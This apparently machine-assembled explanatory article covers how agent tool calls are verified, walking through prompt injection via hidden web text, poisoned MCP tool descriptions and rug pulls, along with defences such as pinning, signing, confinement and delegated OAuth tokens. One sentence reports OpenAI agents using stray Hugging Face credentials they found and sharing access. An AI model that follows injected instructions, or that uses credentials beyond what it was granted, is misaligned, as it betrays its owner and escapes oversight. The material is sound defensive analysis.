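# Provenance and trust verification for tool calls in LLM-based autonomous systems

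## How a tool call travels from a model to the world

A large language model produces text. To let it act, developers add software that treats certain pieces of that text as requests and carries them out, for example by sending an email, writing to a database, paying an invoice or moving a machine. Each request, called a tool call or function call, is a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments. An agent is the model together with the software that lets it act through tools over several steps. The runtime is the ordinary program around the model that builds its input, reads its tool calls and executes them.

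An agent acts for an owner, often on infrastructure run by a separate operator, so several parties have reason to check its tool calls. The owner wants to know that an email went to the right recipient. The operator may have to show an auditor what happened. A bank that receives a payment order wants to know who authorized it. All of them need provenance, the recorded history of a value or action, and reason to trust that record. Research on the problem combines computer security principles from the 1970s and standard cryptography with newer work on weaknesses specific to language models.

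### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to a colleague, Ana Ruiz. The agent has one tool that fetches a page and another that takes a recipient and a body and sends an email. Although the user would hardly think to say so, the page may determine the body of the email, since a summary has to depend on its source, but it must not determine the recipient.

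The runtime first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read. The context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a definition of each tool: its name, a prose description, and a schema that formally states the tool's arguments and their types. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's service inserts these definitions into the system message in a syntax OpenAI trained the model on. Anthropic's *How tool use works* notes that the model never receives a tool's implementation, only the schema and later the result, so a description that misstates what the code does already looks the same to the model at this stage as an accurate one.

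The model then generates its output. In the format OpenAI published for its open-weight gpt-oss models, a header names the function as the recipient of the message, the arguments follow in JSON (a common notation for structured data), and a special token signals the runtime to stop generating and take over. As Anthropic puts it, "the model never runs anything on its own." The model proposes an action and ordinary code performs it, so that code can also block it. Verification depends heavily on this division because engineers can inspect and test ordinary code in ways they cannot yet inspect a model.

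Next the runtime parses the text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the parts of a call as the tool's name, an input that conforms to the schema, and an identifier used later to match the result to the request. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls follow the schema reliably; without it, conformity is best effort. The runtime then dispatches the call. In the simplest case, a few lines of code match the name against a list of known functions, extract the arguments and run the function. OpenAI's sample code for an email function rejects only unknown function names and passes on whatever recipient and body the model supplied, without checking the recipient against the user's request.

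Alternatively, the runtime sends the call to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents and executes calls to them. A third party often controls this server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this exchange. Its maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). According to *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client, which is the part of the runtime that implements the protocol, first requests a list of tools, and the server returns their definitions. The client later sends a tool's name and arguments, and the server returns content and an error flag.

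Both the tool and the caller can be misidentified at this point. Tool names are unique only within a single server, so two servers may both offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves can share a name. Since July 2026, each MCP request has travelled independently of any session and carried the client's name and capabilities. The client supplies that name itself, and any program could supply the same one. Model Context Protocol lists a separate framework for authentication and authorisation over web connections among the protocol's components.

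The function runs and sends the email, and the runtime adds the result to the context as a new message. The model reads it and either makes another call or finishes. In the example, the loop runs twice, once for the page and once for the email. The two calls may run in different organisations, because Anthropic runs its web-fetching tool on its own servers, whereas the application's developer would run the email tool. The developer then receives Anthropic's report of the fetch without handling the fetch itself.

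A result is also only the server's report of what it did. A tool server can return success for an email that it dropped, or that it delivered and copied elsewhere, and the agent will then repeat the error to the user. MCP lets a server publish a schema for its results, but a false result can still match the schema.

Model Context Protocol recommends that clients log tool usage for audit but does not require it. Whoever keeps an ordinary log can usually edit it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a curated review of 71 works, found little reporting of tamper-protected traces. It also notes that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, a distinction that logs tend not to make clear. A log may show that the agent read the page before it chose a recipient, without showing whether the page had anything to do with the choice.

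### Prompt injection

The fetched page enters the same sequence of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the user's request. Suppose the page contains a hidden line, in white type on a white background, that tells AI assistants to send their summary to a different address. This is prompt injection, which is text that someone places in untrusted content so that the model treats it as an instruction. Untrusted content is anything an outsider could have written, including web pages, emails and tool results. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails built to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

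The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that the comparison is misleading. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping the user's text separate from the command, whatever the text contains. A language model can't enforce that separation because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. OpenAI's gpt-oss format labels each message with a role and ranks tool output lowest when instructions conflict, but the model itself has to apply that ranking and can make mistakes.

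David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. If nobody can remove the confusion, designers should limit the harm it can cause with deterministic safeguards outside the model. David C relays a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading. The rule is safe but coarse. A stranger who publishes a web page has no right to send mail from the user's account, so an agent that had read the page would lose its email tool and could not finish the task in the example. A finer rule would let the page influence the email's body but not its recipient, which requires tracking where each argument in the tool call came from.

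Neither tool in the example looks dangerous alone. In a post about tool descriptions, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) observe that users routinely combine tools from several servers, so risk depends on the session as a whole. They quote a proposal to label tools that read private data, see untrusted content or can send data out. The runtime would then prevent all three kinds from being used together in any execution that untrusted content has touched.

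### Valid form without authority

If the injection works, the model emits a call to the email tool with the attacker's address as the recipient and an accurate summary as the body. The JSON parses, the function exists, both arguments are strings as the schema requires, and the mail server recognises the user's account. The call passes every check on form, even though the user never authorised the email.

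A schema describes which calls a tool can process, but the owner may have authorized only some of them for this task. Model Context Protocol accordingly lists input validation and access control as separate duties of a server. Yet access control at the mail server would not catch the call either, because the user is allowed to write to anyone. The call is wrong because the user named Ana Ruiz, and only the owner's side of the system has that information.

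Sometimes a developer can set a tool's arguments in code instead of letting the model choose them. OpenAI recommends this for arguments the application already knows, such as the order number in a refund function. The advice is about reliable design, but it also improves security. If the runtime looks up Ana's address before the agent opens the page, and gives the model an email tool whose only argument is the body, no text on the page can redirect the message through that tool. The method fails when the agent has to find the recipient as it works, for example when it must identify a document's author and write to them.

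The vocabulary for all this goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which distinguished authenticating (verifying the identity of whoever makes a request) from authorising (granting access). It also set out design principles, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. In the example, the component that fetches pages would hold no mail credentials, and the email tool would reach only Ana for the length of the task. Complete mediation means that the system checks whether every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check, since permissions change.

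For an agent, complete mediation requires a gate, a deterministic check that each call must pass immediately before it executes. The gate has to cover retries, calls from scripts the agent has written, and calls whose arguments have changed since the user approved them. The same issue arises in MCP with handles, the identifiers (of a shopping basket, for example) that a model carries from one call to the next. Model Context Protocol warns that a handle "is a name, not a capability". For Saltzer and Schroeder, a capability was an unforgeable ticket whose presentation proves authority. A handle does not prove authority, so a server that authenticates its callers should check their authority over the basket each time they use its handle.

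### Four integrity properties

Least privilege and complete mediation constrain a system but don't define a correct run. In a May 2026 position paper, *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues propose a definition by analogy with compilers. A compiler translates a program through intermediate forms into machine instructions, and it is correct if the result behaves as the source program prescribes. Researchers have proved this for CompCert, a realistic C compiler. An agent similarly turns a request into a plan, then tool calls, then operations on a computer, and Qu and colleagues want those operations to preserve the user's intent. An obvious weakness of the analogy is that user requests lack the precise semantics that make such a proof possible for C. For example, "email the summary to Ana" doesn't specify which Ana or how long the summary should be.

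They derive four properties, all of which must hold together.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | A tool does only what its interface and documentation declare | An image-generation add-on hides code that steals the user's SSH key, a login credential |
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | An agent with the task of summarising an email obeys a line inside it and forwards all files to an attacker |
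| Data flow integrity | Data in arguments goes only where rules about its source allow | A planted line in a log file leads the agent to include secret settings in a report to a teammate |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant manipulation of the evidence leaves the decision unchanged | Self-praise in a submitted paper wins it a better review from a reviewing agent |

Judgment integrity has a formal statement. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted material the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. Let δ be an insertion that would not alter the answer of a correct reasoner. The property requires, for every such δ,

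*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *d* ⊕ δ is the material with the insertion. A page that flatters its own product can violate this in the running example even if the right tool sends the email to Ana and the body comes only from the page. Architecture helps little, because the agent cannot summarise a page it does not read. The definition also presupposes a correct answer against which to call an insertion irrelevant, and for a summary people may disagree about that.

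Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties suffice by dividing each step of an agent into reasoning, constructing an action and executing it, and assigning a property to each way an attacker could corrupt one of these. They then rate eleven defences based on their designs, without running attacks of their own, and find that none fully enforces all four properties. CaMeL, which derives its sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone and tracks data between them, receives full marks for instructions and data flow. It receives none for the other two properties because it trusts its tools and leaves the model's assessments unprotected. Defences for OpenClaw, an agent framework with an open market in add-ons, do more to confine the tools. Three of these (IronClaw, SeClaw and SecureClaw) address all four properties, but only partially, and mostly with heuristics that an attacker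 might evade.

Strong guarantees also limit what an agent can do. An agent that plans without seeing untrusted content struggles when its next step depends on what it reads. This problem doesn't arise with the email to Ana, because the user fixed both the steps and the recipient in advance.

### Hashes, keyed hashes and signatures

The four properties presuppose an authenticated user, and a run could satisfy all four without leaving evidence for an outsider to confirm that it did. Three cryptographic tools provide much of that evidence.

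A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. If the runtime stores the fingerprint of an email when the user approves it, it can detect any later change by computing the fingerprint again just before sending and comparing the two. The function works on exact bytes, so two programs that write the same arguments in a different order will get different fingerprints unless they agree on a fixed form. Because anyone can compute a hash, this check can't detect an intruder who replaces both the email and the stored fingerprint.

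A keyed hash closes that gap with a secret key. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and a receiver with the same key recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. A runtime and a tool server that share a key can therefore detect forged or altered calls between them. However, neither can prove to a third party that the other produced a tag, because either of them could have produced it.

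A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature was made with the private key. A mail server can therefore issue a signed receipt that an auditor can verify years later without sharing a secret with the server. The auditor still has to learn from a trustworthy source whose public key it is. A signature also remains valid when someone resends an old message, so signers include a time or a single-use number. If the mail server signs a false statement that it delivered an email to Ana, the signature will still verify.

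## Checking a tool before it is used

Before the first call to a tool, the model receives only its name, description and schema. The runtime also has a record of the server's address or which package it installed. None of this information shows what the tool's code does. Before allowing the tool to be used, the system's owner can confirm that its definition comes from a known publisher and matches a fixed text, and can limit what its code can access.

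### Descriptions as instructions

The runtime puts every tool's description into the context, whether or not the model calls that tool, so one tool's description can change how the model uses another. Tool poisoning exploits this by hiding instructions for the model in a description. Suppose the agent that emails Ana Ruiz also has a third-party clock tool whose description says that all outgoing mail must go to a relay address. The model may then enter that address as the recipient when it calls the genuine email tool. This can happen even if neither the web page nor the mail server is malicious and the clock tool never runs.

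Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow poisoned tool descriptions in *MCPTox*. They used 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. For each test, they added one poisoned tool to the list in the model's system prompt, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded its tool calls. Some of the poisoned tools imitated a common function, such as telling the time. Others were presented as background checks for any file operation, or changed an argument such as an email's recipient. An attack counted as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious act. The paper reports 1,348 test cases, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.

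Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused less than 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, which they attribute to better instruction-following. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models are still vulnerable on the same benchmark when run without defences. In each model's worst attack category, attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time against Qwen-3.8-27B, 56.5% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 86.9% against OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. These worst-case rates aren't comparable with the earlier average. However, gpt-5.6-luna refused 28% of the time, far more than any model in the original study.

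Wang and colleagues found that attack text written for web pages and tool results almost never worked when they moved it into a tool description. In their explanation, such text only names a malicious act, while an effective poisoned description also says when to act and gives a plausible reason. A filter built to detect injections in web pages may therefore miss poisoned tool descriptions.

### Changed definitions and look-alikes

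Even a careful reading at installation covers only the tool's text at that time. In a rug pull, a server offers a harmless tool until users trust it, then changes the definition or the code. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) demonstrates one on a server built with a reference software kit. After the user approved a directory-listing tool, its description changed between the first and second requests for the tool list, and the protocol gave no signal of the change. In the same study, text written in invisible Unicode characters did not appear on the approval screen but still reached the model.

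*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, attributes rug pulls to the protocol's lack of integrity checks on tool definitions and notes that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. It also lists changes that leave the definition intact, such as a back door in the server's code or a malicious update to a library the server depends on.

An attacker can publish a look-alike tool without changing any existing one, either by picking a name one letter away from a popular package's or by copying a popular tool's name and description into another marketplace. The ClawHavoc campaign used a similar kind of disguise on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw's add-ons, which are called skills. Each skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts. Qu and colleagues describe malicious skills that posed as wallet, trading and productivity tools and delivered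 code to steal passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. They report over 1,000 such skills in one passage and hundreds in another.

### Pinning and signing

Pinning guards against later changes by tying an approval to an exact text. When the user approves a tool, the runtime writes its definition *D*₀ in a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, and stores the hash *H*(canon(*D*₀)). Each time it fetches the definition again, it computes the hash of the new text *D* and offers the tool to the model only if

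*H*(canon(*D*)) = *H*(canon(*D*₀)).

If a tool's hash doesn't match that of the approved version, the system withholds the tool until someone approves the new version. The hash should cover everything the model will read, including invisible characters and the descriptions of individual arguments. It should also cover the server's address, because the same text could otherwise lead to a different machine.

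Two hashes of a tool description can be compared reliably only if both were computed from the same canonical form. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, describes a check that hashed raw descriptions and compared the results with stored hashes. The software that stored the hashes had first stripped surrounding whitespace from the descriptions, and the mismatch produced 34 false reports of stale entries out of 781.

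Legitimate updates also invalidate a pin. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked successive versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and withdrawn another 22.1% by the latest versions. If every modification requires a full approval, users will probably start approving without reading. A client can make review easier by showing only the differences from the approved text. A more basic weakness of pinning is that it relies on the first version being safe, so a description that was poisoned from the start will still match its hash.

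A publisher's signature shows who published a tool definition. The publisher signs the canonical definition, and the runtime verifies the signature before showing the tool to the model. This check detects any alteration by an intruder at a registry or on the network. A rug pull by the publisher still passes because the publisher can sign the new text too.

*Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, a design document for a security layer on top of MCP, addresses both poisoning and rug pulls. In designs of this type, the publisher signs each definition along with its version number, and the client asks for fresh approval when the version changes. The client still needs to keep the hash, since a dishonest publisher could sign two texts under one number. It should also reject any version older than the one it last accepted, or an attacker could bring back a signed release with a known flaw.

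### Registries and build provenance

A signature is useful only if the client knows whose key made it. Registries help by controlling who may publish under a name. The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, uses names based on reversed web domains, such as com.example/mail, or on GitHub accounts. To publish under a name, a developer must prove control of the domain or account. This stops anyone who doesn't control example.com from publishing under com.example, but someone who registers a similar domain can still publish under a similar name. The registry leaves security scanning to the package registries that host the code and to services that build on its listings.

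A scanner that reads only registry records will miss a poisoned tool description. The registry's description field holds at most 100 characters and does not contain the tool descriptions that steer a model. The server supplies those separately, when a client asks for them.

Bharti examined how quickly those records change, using 120 snapshots taken over 89 days in 2026 as the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers. About 12% of the records present at the start of a 30-day period changed within it, but only 3.3% changed their descriptions. Rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often would have caught about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, because few of them had changed a description before. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically sweeping the whole registry. There were about 39 hash changes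 a day in the last month of the study, which an automated scanner could handle.

A verified name may still lead to a package that doesn't match its published source code. Software developers faced this problem before agents existed, and three of their projects apply directly:

- in-toto lets a project's owner sign a plan that lists the steps from source to package and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its inputs and outputs, so a verifier can check that nothing changed between steps.
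- SLSA sets graded requirements for build provenance, a statement of which source and which build process produced a package. At the higher levels a hosted build service signs the statement and protects the signing key from the build itself.
- Sigstore removes the need to guard a signing key for years. A developer or build service proves its identity through an existing login, receives a certificate that lasts minutes, signs the package, and enters the signature in a public log.

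With these records, a runtime about to install the email tool can use the package's hash to check that a named build service built it from a particular version of a particular repository. The check catches a package that an intruder swapped after the build, but a malicious package will pass if it was built faithfully from malicious source published in the open. The runtime also needs the package itself to run the check. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the client can't hash the code and needs other proof of what is running there, such as attestation by the server's hardware.

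### Requirements in the current MCP specification

The July 2026 version of the MCP specification, which is still current, uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations in its rules on tools. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

| Subject | Rule | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations, which are a server's own hints about a tool's behaviour | Clients must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server | How a client decides which servers to trust |
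| Changes to the tool list | A server that has declared support for change notices should send them to clients that subscribe | A server need not declare support, and a malicious one can stay silent |
| Tool names | Names should be unique within a server, and clients that combine servers should tell duplicates apart, for example with a prefix | Another server can copy a tool's name and description |
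| Human control | Applications should show which tools the model can use and ask for confirmation of operations | Whether the user sees the full text that the model receives |
| Integrity of definitions | The rules on tools define no signature and no pinned hash | Clients have to add both themselves |

The rule on annotations was a compromise. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say they agreed to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it, based on the information the client has about the server.

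One Model Context Protocol requirement that bears on rug pulls forbids a server to vary its tool list between connections or as a side effect of other requests on the connection. A server that rewrites a description after its third call therefore breaks the rules, but a client can detect the change only if it has kept the earlier text. The protocol does allow the list to change over time and to depend on the caller's credentials, for example to hide tools the caller has no permission to use. An auditor whose credentials differ from the owner's may therefore inspect a different list.

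### What audits have found

Neither a signature nor a registered name establishes that a tool is safe, so somebody has to examine the tool itself. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces that did not require a security review. They analysed the 31,132 skills that remained after filtering and report at least one vulnerability in 8,126 of them (26.1%).

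The audit first selected candidates with pattern-matching rules and a set of text classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each candidate in full and judged whether it was vulnerable. Liu and colleagues tested the method on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. It flagged 82.5% of the skills the researchers had labelled vulnerable, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable by their labels. Liu and colleagues estimate that the true share of vulnerable skills is 23% to 30%, allowing for measurement error and variation between runs of the model.

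"Vulnerability" here covers deliberate theft, careless code and patterns that could merely enable harm, such as a dependency with no fixed version, and the method cannot reliably distinguish them. A smaller group, 5.2% of skills, has high-severity patterns, which the paper regards as strong signs of malicious intent. But the type of pattern alone determines severity, so a skill that downloads and runs a remote script counts as high-severity whatever its purpose. The 5.2% figure could also be too low, because the audit left out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and marketplaces may have removed malicious skills faster than others.

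Reading code can't show how a deployed server behaves. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) probed servers on the public internet during July 2026, confirmed 640 and ran active tests on 414. The tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including servers that let a caller inject database commands or reach internal cloud services. Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting a program limited access to an account. That is serious for a server that runs shell commands but much less so for one that gives out public weather data. Between two runs three days apart, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared. Padilla reads this as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, though short-lived test servers would produce the same pattern. Either way, an audit of a remote server can become useless within days.

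Automated scanners also raise many false alarms. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study based on MCPZoo, a large collection of running servers, in which a manual check confirmed fewer than half of a sample of scanner alerts. In the paper's own random sample of the registry, the most common reason for losing a server was that it never started, so not every registered server can be tested live.

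### Confinement to declared resources

Confinement limits the damage from a tool that passed review but shouldn't have. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission system of Android phones to MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or making outgoing connections. When the agent starts the server, the user narrows each kind to a specific directory or web address. The server then runs in a container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges and receives only the approved ones. If the agent requests a kind of access the manifest doesn't list, execution stops.

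One example is a Google Maps server whose description and code look harmless. When the agent asks for details of a place, the code builds a different network address from a list of character codes and sends the request there. A reviewer could easily miss this. The container blocks the connection without analyzing the code, because the user approved only Google's address.

Bühler and colleagues tested whether developers could adopt the scheme with little effort by having language models write manifests for 296 popular servers from their source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' maintainers, and those who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. Enforcement added 0.6 milliseconds on average. However, the container downloads and installs the server's package before it applies the network rules, so any code that runs during installation has unrestricted network access.

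Confinement also cannot stop a tool from misusing access that it legitimately holds. An email tool limited to one mail server and no files can't steal an SSH key, but it can still send a blind copy of every message to an attacker through that server. Confinement doesn't stop the attack in the poisoned clock description either, because the email tool sends to the wrong recipient over an approved connection. Bühler and colleagues exclude attacks that manipulate only the model's reasoning or output, and acknowledge that access control cannot prevent misuse within permitted boundaries.

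### A theorem about review before admission

Li and colleagues prove that some kinds of evidence can never justify dropping the checks on a tool's later calls, even after a thorough review. Their example is a pair of mail skills with the same interface and the same code, which sends whatever body text it receives. The skills differ only in their written specifications, which contain the model's instructions for composing the body. The safe skill's specification prescribes a fixed template, while the leaking skill's instructs the model to copy a credential from the context into the email. Inspecting the code reveals no problem with either skill, because the leak arises in the text that the model supplies.

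The theorem concerns a single exit, a point where data leaves the system, which here is the sending of the email. Let *c* be everything in the agent's context except a secret *s*, and let *P*(*K*, *c*, *s*) be the probability distribution of what leaves through the exit when the agent uses skill *K* with no check there. The leak of *K* in context *c* is

Δ(*K*, *c*) = sup *d*(*P*(*K*, *c*, *s*₀), *P*(*K*, *c*, *s*₁)),

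where the supremum runs over all pairs of secrets *s*₀ and *s*₁, and *d* measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. The template skill has a leak of 0, since the email is the same whatever the credential. If the model obeys the other specification, the leak is close to 1.

A reviewer examines evidence about each skill and decides either to keep the run-time check at the exit or to remove it. The reviewer is sound if no skill ever leaks more than a tolerance δ as a result. Li and colleagues assume two conditions:

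1. The evidence leads to the same judgment on a safe skill *K*₀, whose leak is 0 in every context, and on a leaking skill *K*₁.
2. The attacker can bring about a context *c* in which Δ(*K*₁, *c*) > δ.

Under these conditions, a sound reviewer who relies on that judgment alone must keep the check for both skills. The judgment is the same for both, so a reviewer who removed the check for *K*₀ would also remove it for *K*₁, which would then leak more than δ in the attacker's context. As a result, the honest skill's calls remain subject to a check they don't need.

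The result means that code analysis alone cannot justify skipping run-time checks when the same code could come with either kind of specification. It also applies to software that extracts a skill's behaviour from its specification, if an attacker can change the meaning in a way the software misses. Li and colleagues point out that such reviews are circular, because the reviewer relies on text that the attacker wrote and that the agent will later follow.

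The theorem depends mostly on its first condition, which someone has to establish for each type of evidence. The theorem does not apply to evidence that distinguishes the two skills. A pinned hash distinguishes them trivially, because their specifications differ, but it identifies only which skill is installed, not which is safe. Code analysis can be enough when the code does not use the secret and the model's inputs to the code do not depend on it, as in a library call with fixed arguments. The mail skills do not meet these conditions because the model writes the message body from a context that contains the credential.

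The theorem also does not cover trust in a publisher. An owner may accept a skill because a known company signed it, relying on the company instead of an analysis of the skill. Reviewers can still reject skills they find to be malicious, since the theorem restricts only the removal of later checks. Li and colleagues put their check immediately before each call executes, when the body of the email exists and the runtime can still stop the call.

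## Establishing who is calling and on whose authority

A tool server that has passed every review must still determine which calls to accept. When the email tool receives a request to write to Ana Ruiz, its server must verify which software sent the request and whether that software's user allowed it.

### Shared credentials and the confused deputy

The quickest way to connect an agent to a tool is a service credential, a password or API key that belongs to an application instead of a person. Suppose a company runs one email agent for 200 employees with a single key. Every request reaches the mail server under the same identity, so the server's log cannot show which employee asked for a message. It also cannot show whether the agent sent the message or someone else did with a copy of the key. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a hypothetical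 employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant uses a shared administrator account, the change looks legitimate because it came from an administrator, but the log does not record Emily's request or anyone's approval.

An agent that uses the user's login creates the opposite problem, because the log then shows only the user. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's shopping agent, partly for this reason. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself as an agent and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the credentials go into secure storage that the model never reads. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each request, but any program can copy or omit it.

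A shared credential can also lead to the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy, who named it in 1988, described a compiler with permission to write usage statistics to a system directory that also held billing records. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. The compiler was acting on two authorities, its own and the user's, and the operating system had no way to determine which applied to that write.

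A company's email agent may hold a key that opens every mailbox. An employee who isn't allowed to read the finance director's mailbox can then ask the agent to search it, and the server will comply. The employee doesn't need prompt injection to do this. If the agent instead calls with authority delegated by the employee, the server checks the employee's own permissions and refuses the request.

### A delegated call, step by step

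OAuth allows this kind of delegation without handing over a password. A separate authorisation server signs the user in and issues an access token, a credential for one program to use one service on the user's behalf. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth 2.1 to tool servers. For the email tool, the process runs as follows:

1. The runtime calls the mail server without a token. The server refuses and points to its authorisation server. It should also list the scopes that the call needs, which are named categories of permission such as "send mail".
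2. The runtime opens the user's browser at the authorisation server, naming the mail server as the token's audience, the only service that may accept it. The user signs in and approves.
3. The authorisation server returns a short-lived code, which the runtime exchanges for the token. The runtime must also present a secret whose hash it sent in step 2, so a program that intercepts the code cannot use it.
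4. The runtime attaches the token to every request it sends to the mail server.
5. The mail server verifies that the token is genuine and unexpired, names this server as its audience and covers the required scope. It then runs the tool.

The model should not handle the token. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving a language model access to credentials, because injected text could lead the model to disclose them.

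The audience check stops a malicious clock server from using a token it has received to access the mail server. The Model Context Protocol also forbids servers from passing on tokens they receive. If the mail server needs the user's calendar, it must obtain a separate token for the calendar service.

These rules apply only where developers adopt them. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and local servers that communicate through standard input and output take credentials from their environment instead. Most of the public servers Padilla tested lacked OAuth.

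An agent's token also tends to grow broader during a long task. When a call needs a further scope, the client should request a new token that covers both that scope and those it requested before, which avoids repeated approvals. Companies can remove the individual approval entirely. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) describes an extension from June 2026 that lets a company's identity provider, the service that manages its employees' logins, grant access to approved servers. The authority then comes from the employer, and a valid token no longer shows that the employee agreed to the access.

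### Proof of possession

MCP uses bearer tokens. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares them to cash because, in many systems, anyone who steals one can use it. Agents can also exploit stray credentials. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that OpenAI agents found working Hugging Face credentials during cybersecurity evaluations and shared access information with one another.

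In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension, the authorisation server ties a token to a public key's fingerprint, and the runtime keeps the matching private key. With each request, the runtime uses that private key to sign a short statement containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. Someone who copies only the token cannot produce this signature.

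A DPoP proof does not cover the request body, which carries an MCP call's arguments. A compromised proxy between the runtime and the mail server could therefore replace Ana's address without invalidating the proof. HTTP Message Signatures can close this gap by covering a hash of the body. In September 2026, the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, discussed a proposal to use these signatures with OAuth tokens. Neither method helps if an attacker controls the runtime, because the attacker can then make it sign any call.

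### Narrowing authority along a chain

Suppose the agent starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to write and send the summary. If the agent passes its own token to the sub-agent, the sub-agent receives all of the agent's authority and the mail server cannot tell the two apart.

Token exchange avoids this. The agent presents the user's token and its own credential to the authorisation server, which issues a new token that can have a narrower scope. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, the new token names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the mail server can check both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts this with impersonation, in which the service sees only the user. A further exchange produces a token for the sub-agent, and this token can list the agent as an earlier actor. Under the token-exchange standard, however, earlier actors are listed only for information,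 and servers base access decisions on the user and the current actor.

Every exchange requires a request to the authorisation server. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let any holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. They do this with a chain of keyed hashes. Let *K* be the mail server's secret key and *n* an identifier for permission to send from the user's account:

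*t*₀ = MAC(*K*, *n*)

*t*₁ = MAC(*t*₀, "recipient is Ana Ruiz")

*t*₂ = MAC(*t*₁, "expires at 17:00")

The mail server gives *n* and *t*₀ to the user's mail program. The program adds the restriction on the recipient and passes *n*, that restriction and *t*₁ to the agent. The agent adds the expiry time and passes *n*, both restrictions and *t*₂ to the sub-agent, which sends them to the server along with its email. The server recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with *t*₂ and checks the email against both restrictions.

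The sub-agent would need *t*₁ to remove the expiry time, and it cannot compute *t*₁ from *t*₂. It could add the restriction "recipient is the attacker", but no email addressed to one person would satisfy both restrictions on the recipient. The injected line on the web page therefore cannot redirect the email through this token, even if both models follow it.

Only someone who knows *K* can verify a macaroon. Biscuit, a later design, uses signatures instead. Each block of restrictions contains a fresh public key, and whoever adds the next block signs it with the matching private key. Any service that has the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain.

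Both designs require the service to interpret each restriction, and a stolen token still works within its limits unless a restriction ties it to a key. The basic chain also proves only that authority was narrowed, so an investigator would need separate records to identify who added each restriction and which agents handled the token.

### Signed calls and signed histories

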